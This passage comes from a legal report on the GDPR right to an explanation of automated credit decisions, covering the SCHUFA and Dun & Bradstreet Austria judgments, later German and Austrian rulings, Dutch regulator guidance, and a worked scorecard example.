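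Individual complaints have had wider effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile network operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. Inside Privacy's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets* recounts that the customer complained to the Austrian data protection authority and that the dispute led to the Court of Justice's ruling. Ride-hailing drivers have shared the burden by complaining collectively. A complaint can therefore expose a practice or change the law, but these cases don't show how many people gave up before getting that far.

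The two sides have moved closer together. Edwards and Veale's follow-up article, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), gave individual rights a place alongside impact assessments, judicial review and organisations that act for users. Mike likewise considers explanations legally necessary for contesting a decision but insufficient without genuine human oversight and impact assessments. The two sides still disagree about how much to expect from explanations, and whether the effort spent on them strengthens wider oversight or draws attention away from it.

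### Claims that evidence can test

The case against relying on explanations depends on several factual claims:

- Few people ask for an explanation, and few of those who receive one can use it to get a decision changed.
- Discrimination comes to light through comparisons across many cases, and rarely through individual explanations, even when people pool them.
- Explanation methods can produce plausible accounts that misdescribe the model, and neither the recipients nor the authorities usually notice.
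- An explanation makes people more willing to accept a decision even when the decision is wrong.
- People contest decisions more successfully when they receive reasons for the rule as well as a list of the factors that counted against them.
- Regulators and auditors have the staff, access and independence to find the problems that individuals miss.

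## Which decisions trigger the duty

The right to an explanation that the Court of Justice recognised in 2025 applies to automated decisions, which Article 22(1) defines by three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing (including profiling), and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Someone whose case fails any of these conditions can still get a copy of their data, but the highest courts to rule on the point in Germany and Austria have held that such a person cannot also demand an explanation of the logic involved.

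A legal effect changes a person's rights or status. Examples in the regulators' 2018 guidelines include cancelling a contract, denying a social benefit and refusing entry to a country. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer, but Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The guidelines add access to health services and university admission. Under the guidelines, most targeted advertising has too minor an effect to qualify, but repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty might.

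Some German judges apply a stricter test. They ask whether the contract matters to how the person lives, and whether the person could get the same thing elsewhere, even on much worse terms. Under this test, the applicant in Antwerp might lose his right to an explanation because another lender would lend him €4,000 at twice the interest. The test is hard to reconcile with Recital 71, which gives the refusal of online credit as an example, with no condition about what other lenders would do.

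The GDPR does not define "decision". This omission matters a great deal when one company calculates a score and another acts on it, but hardly at all for the Dublin lender, because its own software refused the loan.

### The agency that scored and the bank that refused

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, holds data on about 68 million people, according to the German consumer federation vzbv (2026). A bank refused a loan to one of these people, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a SCHUFA score. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind the score and asked it to erase entries that OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

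OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, the authority declined to act because it thought SCHUFA had answered sufficiently. OQ then took the authority to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, nobody owed OQ an explanation. The bank had made the decision, but if an employee signed the refusal, the bank could say that the decision was not solely automated. The bank also did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A diagram by Blasek (2025) for a German law conference shows the bank giving no information because it has made no automated decision of its own, and the agency replying with general information of the kind found in its privacy notice. *Transparenz erst,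 wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary for a German digital-rights news site, calls the result "organised irresponsibility".

The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. It was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. The Court went through the three conditions in turn:

- "Decision" is a broad term, and it can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability.
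- Calculating such a probability is profiling, and SCHUFA's software did it automatically.
- The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, so the score itself affects the person significantly.

An agency that produces a score makes an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. National Law Review notes that the Court thereby rejected SCHUFA's argument that any harm comes from the independent decisions of those who use its scores. The duty to explain falls on the agency, which knows the formula.

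The title of Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) leaves out the Court's condition that a score counts as a decision only if someone draws strongly on it. Translation makes that condition harder to interpret. The language of the case was German, and where the English text has "draws strongly", the German requires that the contract depend *maßgeblich* on the score, a word that can mean "decisively" as well as "significantly".

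After the judgment, the Wiesbaden judges still had to decide OQ's case. Article 22 allows automated decisions that national law authorises, and the Court left it to them to determine whether German law validly authorised such decisions. The German legislature wrote a new rule on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, supported the rule's aim but complained in February that the draft still did not provide legal certainty.

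### Proving what the lender did

The SCHUFA judgment made a credit agency's duty to explain its score depend on whether the bank relied on that score. Neither a refused customer nor the agency can see the bank's file. German courts nevertheless required customers to prove that the bank had relied on the score, and several claims failed for that reason.

In January 2025, the regional court (Landgericht, or LG) of Nürnberg-Fürth dismissed one of these claims in *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* ("Merely producing and passing on a score is not an automated decision"). The claimant wanted at least €5,000 in damages and a full account of how the agency had calculated his scores. He produced an email in which his bank refused him an ordinary current account because of the data the agency stored about him. The court noted that the email did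 not mention a score. According to the agency's records, it had not sent that bank a score, because the man was listed in the public register of debtors.

On appeal, OLG Nürnberg (2025) recorded that in July 2022 the agency had reported a "very critical risk" to three other banks and put the probability that the claimant would meet his obligations at 1.93% and 3.92%. A bank seems unlikely to ignore such figures, but the appeal judges still expected him to prove what the banks had done with them.

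In October 2023, a claimant near Munich tried to buy a virtual-reality headset on credit. The lender refused, and its letter said it had reached its decision by means of "a decision within the meaning of Article 22 GDPR". LG München II (2025), in *Rechtmäßigkeit automatisierter Bonitätsscoreerstellung*, still ruled against him. The letter did not show whether the lender had received a SCHUFA score or how much weight it had given one. The judges also doubted that scores decide every case, since SCHUFA generally does not know a person's income or assets, or the details of the loan.

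The ruling follows from how the Court of Justice framed the test, but this man seems to have sued the wrong company. His letter was close to an admission that the lender itself had made an automated decision, so he could have asked the lender for the logic behind it without proving anything about SCHUFA.

Other courts have applied Article 22 more broadly. According to the Nuremberg judges, a Leipzig court held in May 2024 that producing a score is enough to meet the article's conditions. An April ruling by LG Bayreuth (2025), *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, took an intermediate position. It accepted that the lender's reliance on the score matters, but presumed such reliance where the lender pays for the agency's service, unless the agency can show otherwise. A lender that pays for a score presumably uses it, but payment is weak evidence that the score was decisive.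 Since lenders normally pay, the presumption would cover nearly every score an agency sells.

OLG München (2025) returned to the stricter approach in July. It held that Article 22 protects people from being subjected to an automated decision, not from the mere calculation of a probability.

The Leipzig reading omits the condition that the Court of Justice attached to its holding, while the Nuremberg judges wrongly added another. They required that the lender's decision depend decisively on the score and that the lender use no other information. Under the Court's wording, a bank can look at a payslip and still draw strongly on the score. If the Nuremberg version were correct, almost any lender could take its scores outside Article 22 by asking applicants what they earn.

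### The German presumption of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned the rulings in four of these disputes and sent the cases back. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden (OLG Dresden) had ordered SCHUFA to tell four people more about how it had calculated their scores. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that SCHUFA had already sent them their stored data, the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months, and the types of data it had used.

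The court held that a score does not by itself oblige the agency to explain the calculation. The score must have been decisive for a decision with serious consequences, such as a company's refusal of a contract, and the customer has to prove this. But the court made the proof much easier. According to Nicolas (2026) in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the customer at first only has to show that SCHUFA sent the company a score and that an unfavourable decision followed soon afterwards. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive. Hesse (2026) observes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that an outsider could rarely have proved how much weight the company gave the score.

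Under what Hubrig calls the lightning-and-thunder rule, a customer does not have to produce the bank's internal memos if the refusal closely follows a score.

The presumption might have saved the headset buyer's claim. SCHUFA's answers to access requests list the scores it has recently sent out and who received them, so he could have checked whether one went to the lender in October 2023. But he relied on a SCHUFA report from that August and would have needed a newer one. The Nuremberg claimant's complaint about his current account would fail even now, since his bank received no score. This result is less harsh than it sounds, because he knew that the obstacle was his entry in the debtors' register and he did not dispute the entry.

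Courts have yet to decide how soon after a score a refusal must follow for the duty to apply. A refusal within a minute of the score's arrival is easy to link to it, but a landlord who chooses another tenant three weeks later may have had many reasons. If the four claimants succeed, the Dresden court must also decide how much SCHUFA has to explain. The Federal Court of Justice told it only that SCHUFA's 2023 letters would not be enough.

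### Austria's requirement of an actual decision

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) had reached a similar view of the duty's scope some months earlier, though it did not announce a presumption. Its judgment of 11 June 2026 concerned a man who emailed a credit agency in April 2021 to ask what data it held about him. The agency did not explain its logic. The Austrian data protection authority ordered it to do so in January 2022, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the order in November 2025.

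The lower court had found that a mail-order company looked up the man's score on 14 April 2019. The company used such scores to decide whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments, and its system could refuse automatically if a score was too low. The lower court considered this sufficient because the score was a decisive factor in how the company dealt with customers. It did not matter whether the company had turned this man down.

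The agency objected that it should not have to explain a score that might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, at some time". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed, holding that Article 15(1)(h) applies only if there is an automated decision in the sense of Article 22, and that the mere possibility of harm is not enough. It had already rejected the argument that possible harm suffices in December 2025, and it also cited rulings of January and May 2026. More than five years after his email, the man still had no explanation, and the ruling required the lower court to establish whether the company took a specific decision about him, whether the score decisively influenced that decision, and what effect it had on him.

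The German presumption would not have helped him on those findings, because it requires an unfavourable decision as well as a score, and the Austrian judges had only a query before them.

Both courts have thus rejected the wider reading of "at least in those cases" in Article 15(1)(h), which would extend the duty beyond automated decisions. Their reading fits the text reasonably well, since the phrase doesn't specify what else a controller must explain.

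Hubrig objects that if the right arises only after a refusal, people cannot inspect a scoring system before it is used to refuse them, and the right of access serves to limit damage already done. Hubrig goes too far in treating the German rulings as the end of preventive checks, since anyone can still ask an agency for their data at any time and have errors corrected. But a couple about to apply for a mortgage may find no errors in their data and still not understand a low score, and they would have to risk losing the flat to get an explanation.

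The courts' approach also fits badly with the notice that Article 14 requires, because an agency has to send that notice before it can know whether any lender will draw strongly on the score. The sensible solution would be for agencies to give the general explanation whenever they expect buyers to rely on their scores, and the individual explanation only to people who have been refused.

### When an employee's involvement counts

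Human involvement affects whether the duty exists only if it comes before the decision. If an employee genuinely weighs an application before the lender decides, the decision is not solely automated and falls outside Article 22. If software refuses the loan and an employee later reviews the refusal at the applicant's request, the refusal was still an automated decision.

Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, human involvement is genuine only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result does not count, and a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement.

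The Dutch data protection authority published more practical guidance in 2025 after a public consultation. *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making*, a summary on the Dutch government's website Digital Government (2025), reports that human intervention should serve a practical purpose and "not merely be symbolic". The guidance gives examples and questions under five headings: people, technology, design, process and governance.

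The Dublin lender shows why a single test of involvement would not be enough. Suppose it hires an employee to confirm 300 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or one every ninety seconds. The fault would lie in the process rather than the person, because even a well-trained employee with full authority to approve a loan cannot read a bank statement and reconsider a refusal in that time. If the lender allowed half an hour for each refusal but the screen displayed only the words "high risk", the fault would lie in the design. If managers questioned every approval that went against the software but never a refusal that followed it, the employee would soon learn to agree with the software, and the fault would lie in governance.

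How often reviewers overrule the software is useful evidence, but it can be misleading. A reviewer who changes none of 5,000 refusals may be rubber-stamping them, or the software may be sending over only hopeless cases. An authority could find out by sampling the files or by checking whether reviewers notice errors it has planted in test cases.

### Whether a nominal reviewer still lets a firm escape

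The SCHUFA judgment resolves much of Wachter and colleagues' concern about nominal reviewers when an outside agency produces the score. If the bank's employee always follows the score, the bank draws strongly on it, and the score counts as the automated decision. The agency has the same duties even though an employee signs the refusal. A nominal reviewer may even strengthen the applicant's case against the agency, because always agreeing with the score shows how decisive it was.

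The reply is weaker when a lender calculates the score itself. The Court's holding refers to a third party that receives the score, and much of its reasoning concerned the gap between two companies, neither of which would explain the decision. That gap doesn't exist when the lender has its own model, because it already has all the information. One could extend the holding to treat the lender's internal score as the decision whenever its staff draw strongly on it. This would fit the Court's concern that companies should not be able to circumvent Article 22, but it would go beyond what the Court decided. Without that extension, whether Article 22 applies depends on whether the reviewer's involvement was genuine, a question Dutch courts have had to answer in drivers' cases against Uber and Ola.

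SCHUFA was not meant to cover decisions in which a person considers a score but does not treat it as decisive. A loan officer who carefully weighs a poor score against a steady income and then refuses the loan has made a human decision. Even if the score influenced the refusal, the applicant has no right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn how the agency calculated it. Some other laws avoid this result by not requiring a decision to be "solely" automated.

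For agency scores, the German presumption makes it much harder to rely on a sham review, because the customer no longer has to expose it. The agency would have to show that the score was not decisive, and it would need the bank's help. No comparable presumption has emerged for a lender's own software. An applicant who suspects that the lender's reviewer simply approved the software's decision cannot see the records of how long the reviewer spent on the file or how often the reviewer disagreed with the software. A data protection authority can order the lender to hand them over.

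## What an explanation must contain, and when secrets may be withheld

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is the leading case on what a controller must tell people about an automated decision. It arose after a mobile operator refused to sign or renew a €10-a-month phone contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers. The operator refused because the credit agency that now trades as Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK as not creditworthy enough.

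The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in Austria's Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. It had told her only her score and that the calculation gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The score showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the operator's refusal.

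In October 2019 the court ruled against the agency and gave it two weeks to explain the logic or give adequate reasons why it could not. The ruling became final, but the agency sent CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna, which enforces such rulings, to make the agency comply. In January 2020 the city refused, saying the agency had already told her enough, although the court had held the opposite.

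### The court expert's list

CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which now had to write the enforcement order itself. As the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022) explained when it referred the case to the Court of Justice, such an order must leave no doubt about what the company has to do, because the company pays a penalty for every day it fails to do it. "Meaningful information" is too vague for that, so the court asked a university professor to spell out what the agency owed. The professor's report, which arrived in February 2022, required at least:

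- the data about CK that the agency had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced her score;
- the value the agency had given her for each factor; and
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

CK would see from the intervals how close she was to a better result. For example, if an agency gives everyone aged 30 to 39 the same points, a 39-year-old would learn that her score changes on her next birthday.

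CK could have recalculated her score from these four items, but she could not have known whether the formula was genuine, because a company could easily invent one that gave the right total for a single person. The professor therefore wanted the agency to list the scores it had issued with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, covering at least 100 people. The agency would have to document all of these cases, or at least 25 that the court picked, in the same detail and explain every result that did not fit. If doubts remained, an expert would inspect the agency's systems.

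The Vienna judges went to such lengths because they thought it highly probable that the agency had given false information. The good rating it disclosed contradicted the conclusion the operator had drawn from the real one. The judges argued that the right to an explanation would be useless if people could not check what they were told, since any company could send a false account. They asked the Court of Justice whether Article 15 entitles people to enough information to check an explanation, and what should happen if that information includes trade secrets or other people's data.

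### How the Court read "meaningful information about the logic involved"

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the GDPR means by "meaningful information". It first compared the regulation's translations. Some use a word for "useful", as Selbst and Powles had pointed out. The Romanian version uses "relevant", the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance, and the English and German words can also suggest that the information should be easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

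It read "logic" just as broadly, relying partly on the Czech and Polish texts, which refer to "procedure" and "principles". On the wording alone, a person is therefore entitled to all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which software used their data to reach a particular result.

The Court confirmed that explanations of automated decisions must be concise and intelligible, as Article 12(1) requires. Being concise is in tension with giving "all relevant information", which tends to make an explanation longer.

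The Court resolved it by looking at the purpose of the information. After an automated decision, that purpose is mainly to let people contest the result. Information is therefore relevant if it helps a person contest the result or check that the controller is processing correct data lawfully. A controller can leave out technical detail that serves neither purpose.

Three conclusions follow in the judgment:

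- Sending a complex mathematical formula is not enough, because the recipient will not understand it.
- A detailed description of every step in the process is not enough either. It may be complete, but it is not concise, and the step that mattered may be lost among hundreds that did not.
- Complexity does not release the controller from the duty. However complicated the processing is, the person must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision.

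Under the judgment, a formula alone is not a sufficient explanation, but an agency may attach one to an explanation in plain language. An applicant who knows some statistics might find it the most useful part of the letter. CK could not insist on receiving the formula, however, because the Court also endorsed the regulators' 2018 guidelines, under which controllers do not have to disclose the full algorithm.

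In paragraph 62, the Court said the Vienna judges "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. The Court offered it as one possibility for one kind of case, so a company that assumes any counterfactual will be enough is taking a risk.

### Checking whether the explanation is true

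The Court did not give CK the general power of verification that the Vienna judges had in mind, but it noted that she could check her own data through the ordinary right to a copy. Her contradictory score called for two further remedies. If the agency had withheld the profile it actually sent to the operator, she could demand it, because a score is personal data even when the agency generated it. If that profile differed from the one she had received, the agency had to explain how it had arrived at the profile it sent.

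The agency must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a false account breaches Article 15. But CK can discover that an account is false only through a contradiction like the one in her own file, or through an authority or court that checks whether the agency's letter is accurate.

The judgment settles much of the professor's list, though it does not go through it item by item. CK was entitled to her own data but not to the full formula. The points for each factor and the intervals could count as relevant information if the agency can present them briefly and clearly. CK has no automatic right to see the scores of 100 other people, because those are strangers' data, though a court might examine them on her behalf.

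The case then went back to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien. No later decision appears to have been published, so it is unclear what CK eventually learned or whether the agency ever paid a daily penalty.

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for the country's credit agencies to say that it now expected a high standard. A blanket description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and an answer had to address the individual's case, not just general considerations. The authority added that it could fine companies that broke these rules, including those that had not realised they were infringing the GDPR but could not have doubted that their conduct was unlawful.

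### Four answers to one refusal

A simple example shows what the ruling requires in practice. Suppose a credit agency scores applicants for phone contracts. Each applicant starts with 500 points, gains 20 for each full year at their current address (up to five years) and 2 for every €100 of monthly income, and loses 60 for each missed payment. The phone operator's software accepts applicants with at least 600 points and refuses the rest.

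A woman in Linz has lived at her address for one year, earns €2,500 a month and has one missed payment on record. Her score is 500 + 20 + 50 − 60 = 510, so the software refuses her. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency must explain the score because the operator relies on it. The agency considers four possible replies.

It could send her the formula:

> Score = 500 + 20 × min(y, 5) + 2 × (m ÷ 100) − 60 × p. Threshold: 600.

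This reply is accurate and, apart from the meaning of the letters, complete. It fails on its own, though, because the applicant would have to guess that *y* stands for years at her address and *p* for missed payments, and it omits the figures the agency entered for her. The agency could argue that the Court objected only to *complex* formulas and that this one fits on a single line. The reply would probably pass if the agency wrote the rule in words and added her figures.

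A list of the types of data is easier to read:

> We took into account your address history, your income and your payment behaviour.

This fails too, because she cannot tell whether her address helped or harmed her, how far she fell short, or even that the agency has a missed payment on file. CK's agency had said slightly more, mentioning equal weighting, but the Federal Administrative Court still found that CK could not understand how the agency had arrived at her score. Mentioning it here would not help the woman in Linz either, because even if it were true, she would not know whether her single year at the address counted for or against her.

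The agency's third option is to give her the reasons:

> You scored 510 points and the operator requires 600. Everyone starts with 500. You gained 20 points for one year at your address and 50 for your income of €2,500 a month. You lost 60 points for missing a payment to an energy supplier in March. Each further year at your address, up to five in total, would add 20 points.

This reply should satisfy the ruling. It describes the procedure the agency applied, shows which of her data it used, and takes less than a minute to read. If she never had an account with that energy supplier, she can say so and have the entry corrected. She can also work out that the correction would bring her only to 570, so she will need another argument to get the contract. She might say that she moved a year ago to take a permanent job, and ask a human reviewer to consider whether a short time at an address suggests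 risk in her case.

Finally, the agency could send a counterfactual:

> You would have been accepted if you had had no missed payment and had lived at your address for three years.

That is true, since 500 + 60 + 50 = 610, and it is the kind of explanation the Court suggested. But the agency could have chosen other true statements instead.

| What would have been different | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
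| No missed payment | 570 | refused |
| Five years at the address | 590 | refused |
| No missed payment and two years at the address | 590 | refused |
| No missed payment and three years at the address | 610 | accepted |
| No missed payment and an income of €4,000 | 600 | accepted |
| Five years at the address and an income of €3,000 | 600 | accepted |
| An income of €7,000 | 600 | accepted |
| An income of €7,500 | 610 | accepted |

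An agency that wanted to avoid further questions could tell her only that she would have been accepted with an income of €7,500. This is true but overstates the income she needed, since €7,000 would have given her exactly 600. More seriously, it implies that she must triple her income and omits the missed payment, the one entry that might be wrong. Such a letter should fail under the ruling because it does not let her understand which of her data the agency used. Paragraph 62 also refers to variation in the data "taken into account", which suggests that the agency should cover all the factors that mattered.

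Requiring counterfactuals to be ones that people can act on, such as paying bills on time, would often make them more helpful but would exclude some of the most important ones. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) recounts the case of a Finnish man whose loan application was refused automatically. When he asked why, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He couldn't change either fact, but he needed to know that they had affected the decision in order to complain.

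The safest reply to the woman in Linz would combine the reasons with one or two counterfactuals, including one that shows the effect of removing the missed payment. She could then use the reasons to decide what to dispute and the counterfactuals to judge whether winning would change the outcome.

### The case for keeping a scorecard secret

The reply that helps the applicant most is also the most damaging to the agency, because it reveals the starting score, the pass mark, and how many points a year at an address adds and a missed payment deducts. A competitor who collected a few such replies could copy the entire scorecard.

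Companies have two main arguments against disclosing this much. The first is that an agency may spend years buying data and testing which facts predict unpaid bills, and it will have less reason to do so if rivals can obtain the results for almost nothing. The second is that applicants could game the score. If the woman in Linz knew the rules in the table above, she could reach exactly 600 with two small lies, by claiming five years at her address and an income of €3,000.

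The argument from investment is reasonable, but it justifies withholding a complete model far more than withholding one customer's result. A commercial scorecard may have dozens of factors, each with many intervals, and a single letter would reveal only the values that applied to one person. The invented scorecard is easy to copy because it is so simple, but rivals would need many letters to rebuild a complicated one.

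Gaming is a serious risk only for facts that applicants report themselves and that nobody checks. The operator can check income by asking for a payslip, and missed payments come from other companies' records, which applicants cannot edit. Some changes in behaviour would even benefit the lender. If people pay their bills on time because they know that a missed payment lowers their score by 60 points, the agency has no reason to object, provided they really are better risks.

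Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit agency might meet these conditions for the exact weights in its scoring, but it would struggle to meet them for the fact that it counts missed payments, which anyone in the business would assume.

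### Who decides what stays secret

Austria's data protection act excluded the right of access, as a rule, wherever access would endanger a business or trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this was incompatible with the GDPR. Data protection is not an absolute right, and Recital 63 mentions trade secrets, but under the same recital such concerns should not lead to a refusal of all information. The two interests must be weighed in each case, and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

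If the controller believes that the information it owes contains a trade secret or another person's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court, not the controller, then weighs the competing interests and can order disclosure in full or in part.

This procedure matters only for information that Article 15 requires to begin with. Since the agency does not owe the applicant its full formula, most disputes are likely to concern things like weights, cut-offs and intervals. An authority might let the agency in Linz leave out the points and write instead:

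> Your missed payment in March counted most against you and outweighed the benefit of your income. Your short time at your current address also left you with too few points.

She could still dispute the payment, but she would no longer know that winning the dispute would leave her 30 points short. To protect her right to contest the decision, an authority could let the agency keep its points secret but require it to add one sentence telling her that the correction would not be enough.

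Article 54 of the GDPR reduces the risk to a company of handing a secret to a regulator. It obliges the staff of data protection authorities to keep confidential information secret during and after their employment. The person seeking an explanation is in a weaker position, because she may have to argue about a document she has never seen. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets courts restrict access to confidential documents, but at least one person from each side and their lawyers must be able to see them. The Vienna judges had asked the Court what people must receive, at a minimum, when only a court or authority sees the secret, but it did not specify this.

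### Whether the procedure invites delay

The judgment gives some grounds for Metikoš's fear that companies will use this procedure to delay, because it sets no deadline for the authority's decision. It also leaves unclear whether a company must submit its secrets whenever it limits an explanation or only after someone complains. If companies had to involve the regulator every time they limited an answer to an access request, a large backlog would soon build up. The Datenschutzbehörde seems to prefer the narrower reading, since its letter asks companies that invoke secrecy to make the information available to it "where applicable".

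CK's case shows how long a company can delay giving an explanation. The agency had two weeks to comply in October 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. Part of the delay came from the Court, which suspended the proceedings in December 2022 until it had decided *SCHUFA* and resumed them in February 2024. CK's case delayed others in turn. In one, a complainant had complained to the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) that the data protection authority had failed to decide, and the court suspended that complaint until the ruling in CK's case.

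Appeals can take longer than the regulator's decision, though. In the dispute that the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent back in June 2026, the authority decided within six months of the man's complaint, but the agency's first appeal took almost four years. This is only one case, and the authority would have taken longer if it had needed to examine trade secrets. But a company that wants to delay can already do so by appealing, even without the new procedure.

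Delay would do much less damage if companies immediately sent everything not in dispute. Recital 63 lends some support to this, because a company that sends nothing while it waits for a ruling on one secret is refusing all information for the time being. The agency in Linz could tell the applicant about the missed payment on the day she asks. The payment is a fact about her, not part of the agency's know-how, and she could have it corrected while the regulator considers the rest.

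### The Dutch regulator's draft

The judgment describes what an explanation must achieve and leaves companies to draft it. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of April 2026 is much more detailed, at 31 pages, and separates general from individual explanations.

Organisations would always have to provide a general explanation, usually in a privacy notice before any decision. According to Hogan Lovells, it should cover every category of personal data the system may use and the weight of the factors in aggregate. The individual explanation would follow on request and should include the personal data used as factors, the weight each had in that decision, the steps the algorithm took, any intermediate results such as a score or category, and the connection between the data and the outcome.

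For the phone contract, the general explanation could state that the agency considers time at the current address, monthly income and missed payments, and that missed payments can count most against an applicant. The individual explanation would be much like the letter that gave the woman her reasons. The Dutch authority is asking for more than the Court did, since the judgment never expressly requires an explanation to give the weight of each factor. A Dutch court could decide that a shorter explanation was enough, and companies with secrets to protect have an obvious motive to seek such a ruling.

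The draft splits the explanation into layers so that it can be both complete and brief. The person first sees a short overview of the decision, its consequences, their rights and the data that mattered most, and can then click through to a fuller personal explanation. This is a sensible answer to the problem the Court left to controllers, because readers who want only the main reason can stop at the overview, while those who plan to contest the decision can find more detail.

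The authority also advises on wording. Based on a 2024 ruling of the Amsterdam district court, it says that "may", "could" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation. PPC Land quotes the authority's example of a bad letter, in which a lender tells an applicant that he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The improved version tells him that his application was rejected and that the amount he wanted to borrow influenced the decision most. This is clearer, but if it were the whole explanation, he would still not know how much he could have borrowed.

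The draft accepts that a company may limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system, but never withhold it entirely. The company has to identify a concrete risk, not just a general worry about economic interests. It must also explain as much as it can and tell the person that the explanation is limited, why, and how to complain to the authority or go to court. The company therefore makes the initial decision about what to withhold. This saves the regulator from reviewing many files, but it relies on the person to challenge the decision, which is in tension with the Court's instruction that the controller must hand over the disputed information.

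The draft is strictest about models that nobody can explain. It places systems on a scale from "insightful" to "opaque". Small sets of rules and simple calculations are at the insightful end, such as a formula that predicts the price of a house in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 for each square metre. The invented scorecard belongs there too. Larger rule-based systems and some machine-learning models fall in the middle. Companies can explain these by using counterfactuals or calculating how much each factor contributed, but the authority warns that people may need further information to make sense of the results.

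The authority sees no technique yet that adequately explains automated decisions made by opaque models, such as large neural networks. A company must therefore check whether it can explain such a model's decisions before deploying it. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using opaque systems are unlikely to meet their obligations. The Court did not go that far, but its judgment comes close to implying this. If complexity is no excuse for failing to explain a decision, a company that cannot explain its model should not let it decide alone.

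A company also cannot meet this requirement by asking a large language model to explain its own decision. The authority gives the example of a model that answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9, then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but does not show how the model produced it, and the GDPR requires an explanation of the logic the system applied.

The consultation on the draft closed on 26 May 2026. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the notice for the authority's workshop at a privacy conference five days earlier, promised publication "later this year". No final version appears to have been published by early December, so Dutch companies were still working from a draft that the authority could change.

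## Credit: what lenders and credit agencies have had to explain

When refused applicants in the German cases asked for reasons, they usually received an answer, but it described credit scoring in general and did not explain why the software had turned them down.

### Two fines for unexplained credit card refusals

In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority dealt with a case in which a bank had refused a customer a credit card without giving a reason. The customer had applied on the bank's website, where a form asked about income, occupation and personal details. The bank's software combined the answers with data from outside sources and rejected the application. The customer, who had a good credit score and a high, regular income, asked why the bank considered them a poor risk. The bank replied with general remarks about its scoring method and would not discuss the individual case.

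The authority fined the bank €300,000. It held that a bank must tell a refused customer which data and factors went into the decision and which criteria led to the refusal. It raised the fine because of the bank's turnover and the deliberate design of its application process, and reduced it because the bank had admitted the breach and begun to change its procedures.

Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 on similar facts. Software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit records, and the company did not answer them properly when they asked why. The authority reduced the fine because the company cooperated.

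In both cases the lender's own software made the decision, so nobody could argue that someone else had the duty to explain it. The customers had good reason to be suspicious, because the refusals did not fit their finances. Someone with a middling record would probably not have questioned the same letter. The fines were small by the GDPR's standards (even a small company can be fined up to €20 million, and €300,000 is 1.5% of that). Neither authority announced what reasons the customers eventually received.

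### OQ's score of 85.96%

Getting a credit agency to explain a score is harder, as OQ found in the case that led to the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment. In July 2018 she applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank's easyCredit service. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, classed as a "significantly increased to high risk", and that the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment, and she had met her mortgage commitments.

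SCHUFA's letters to her listed the types of data it uses in general and repeated explanations from its website. Hesse's data protection authority accepted them in June 2020. Three years later, the Berlin authority fined a bank for a similar answer.

The Wiesbaden Administrative Court disagreed with the Hessian authority on 19 November 2025. It held that SCHUFA had to tell OQ

- which of her data it had used, and whether data about her neighbourhood were among them;
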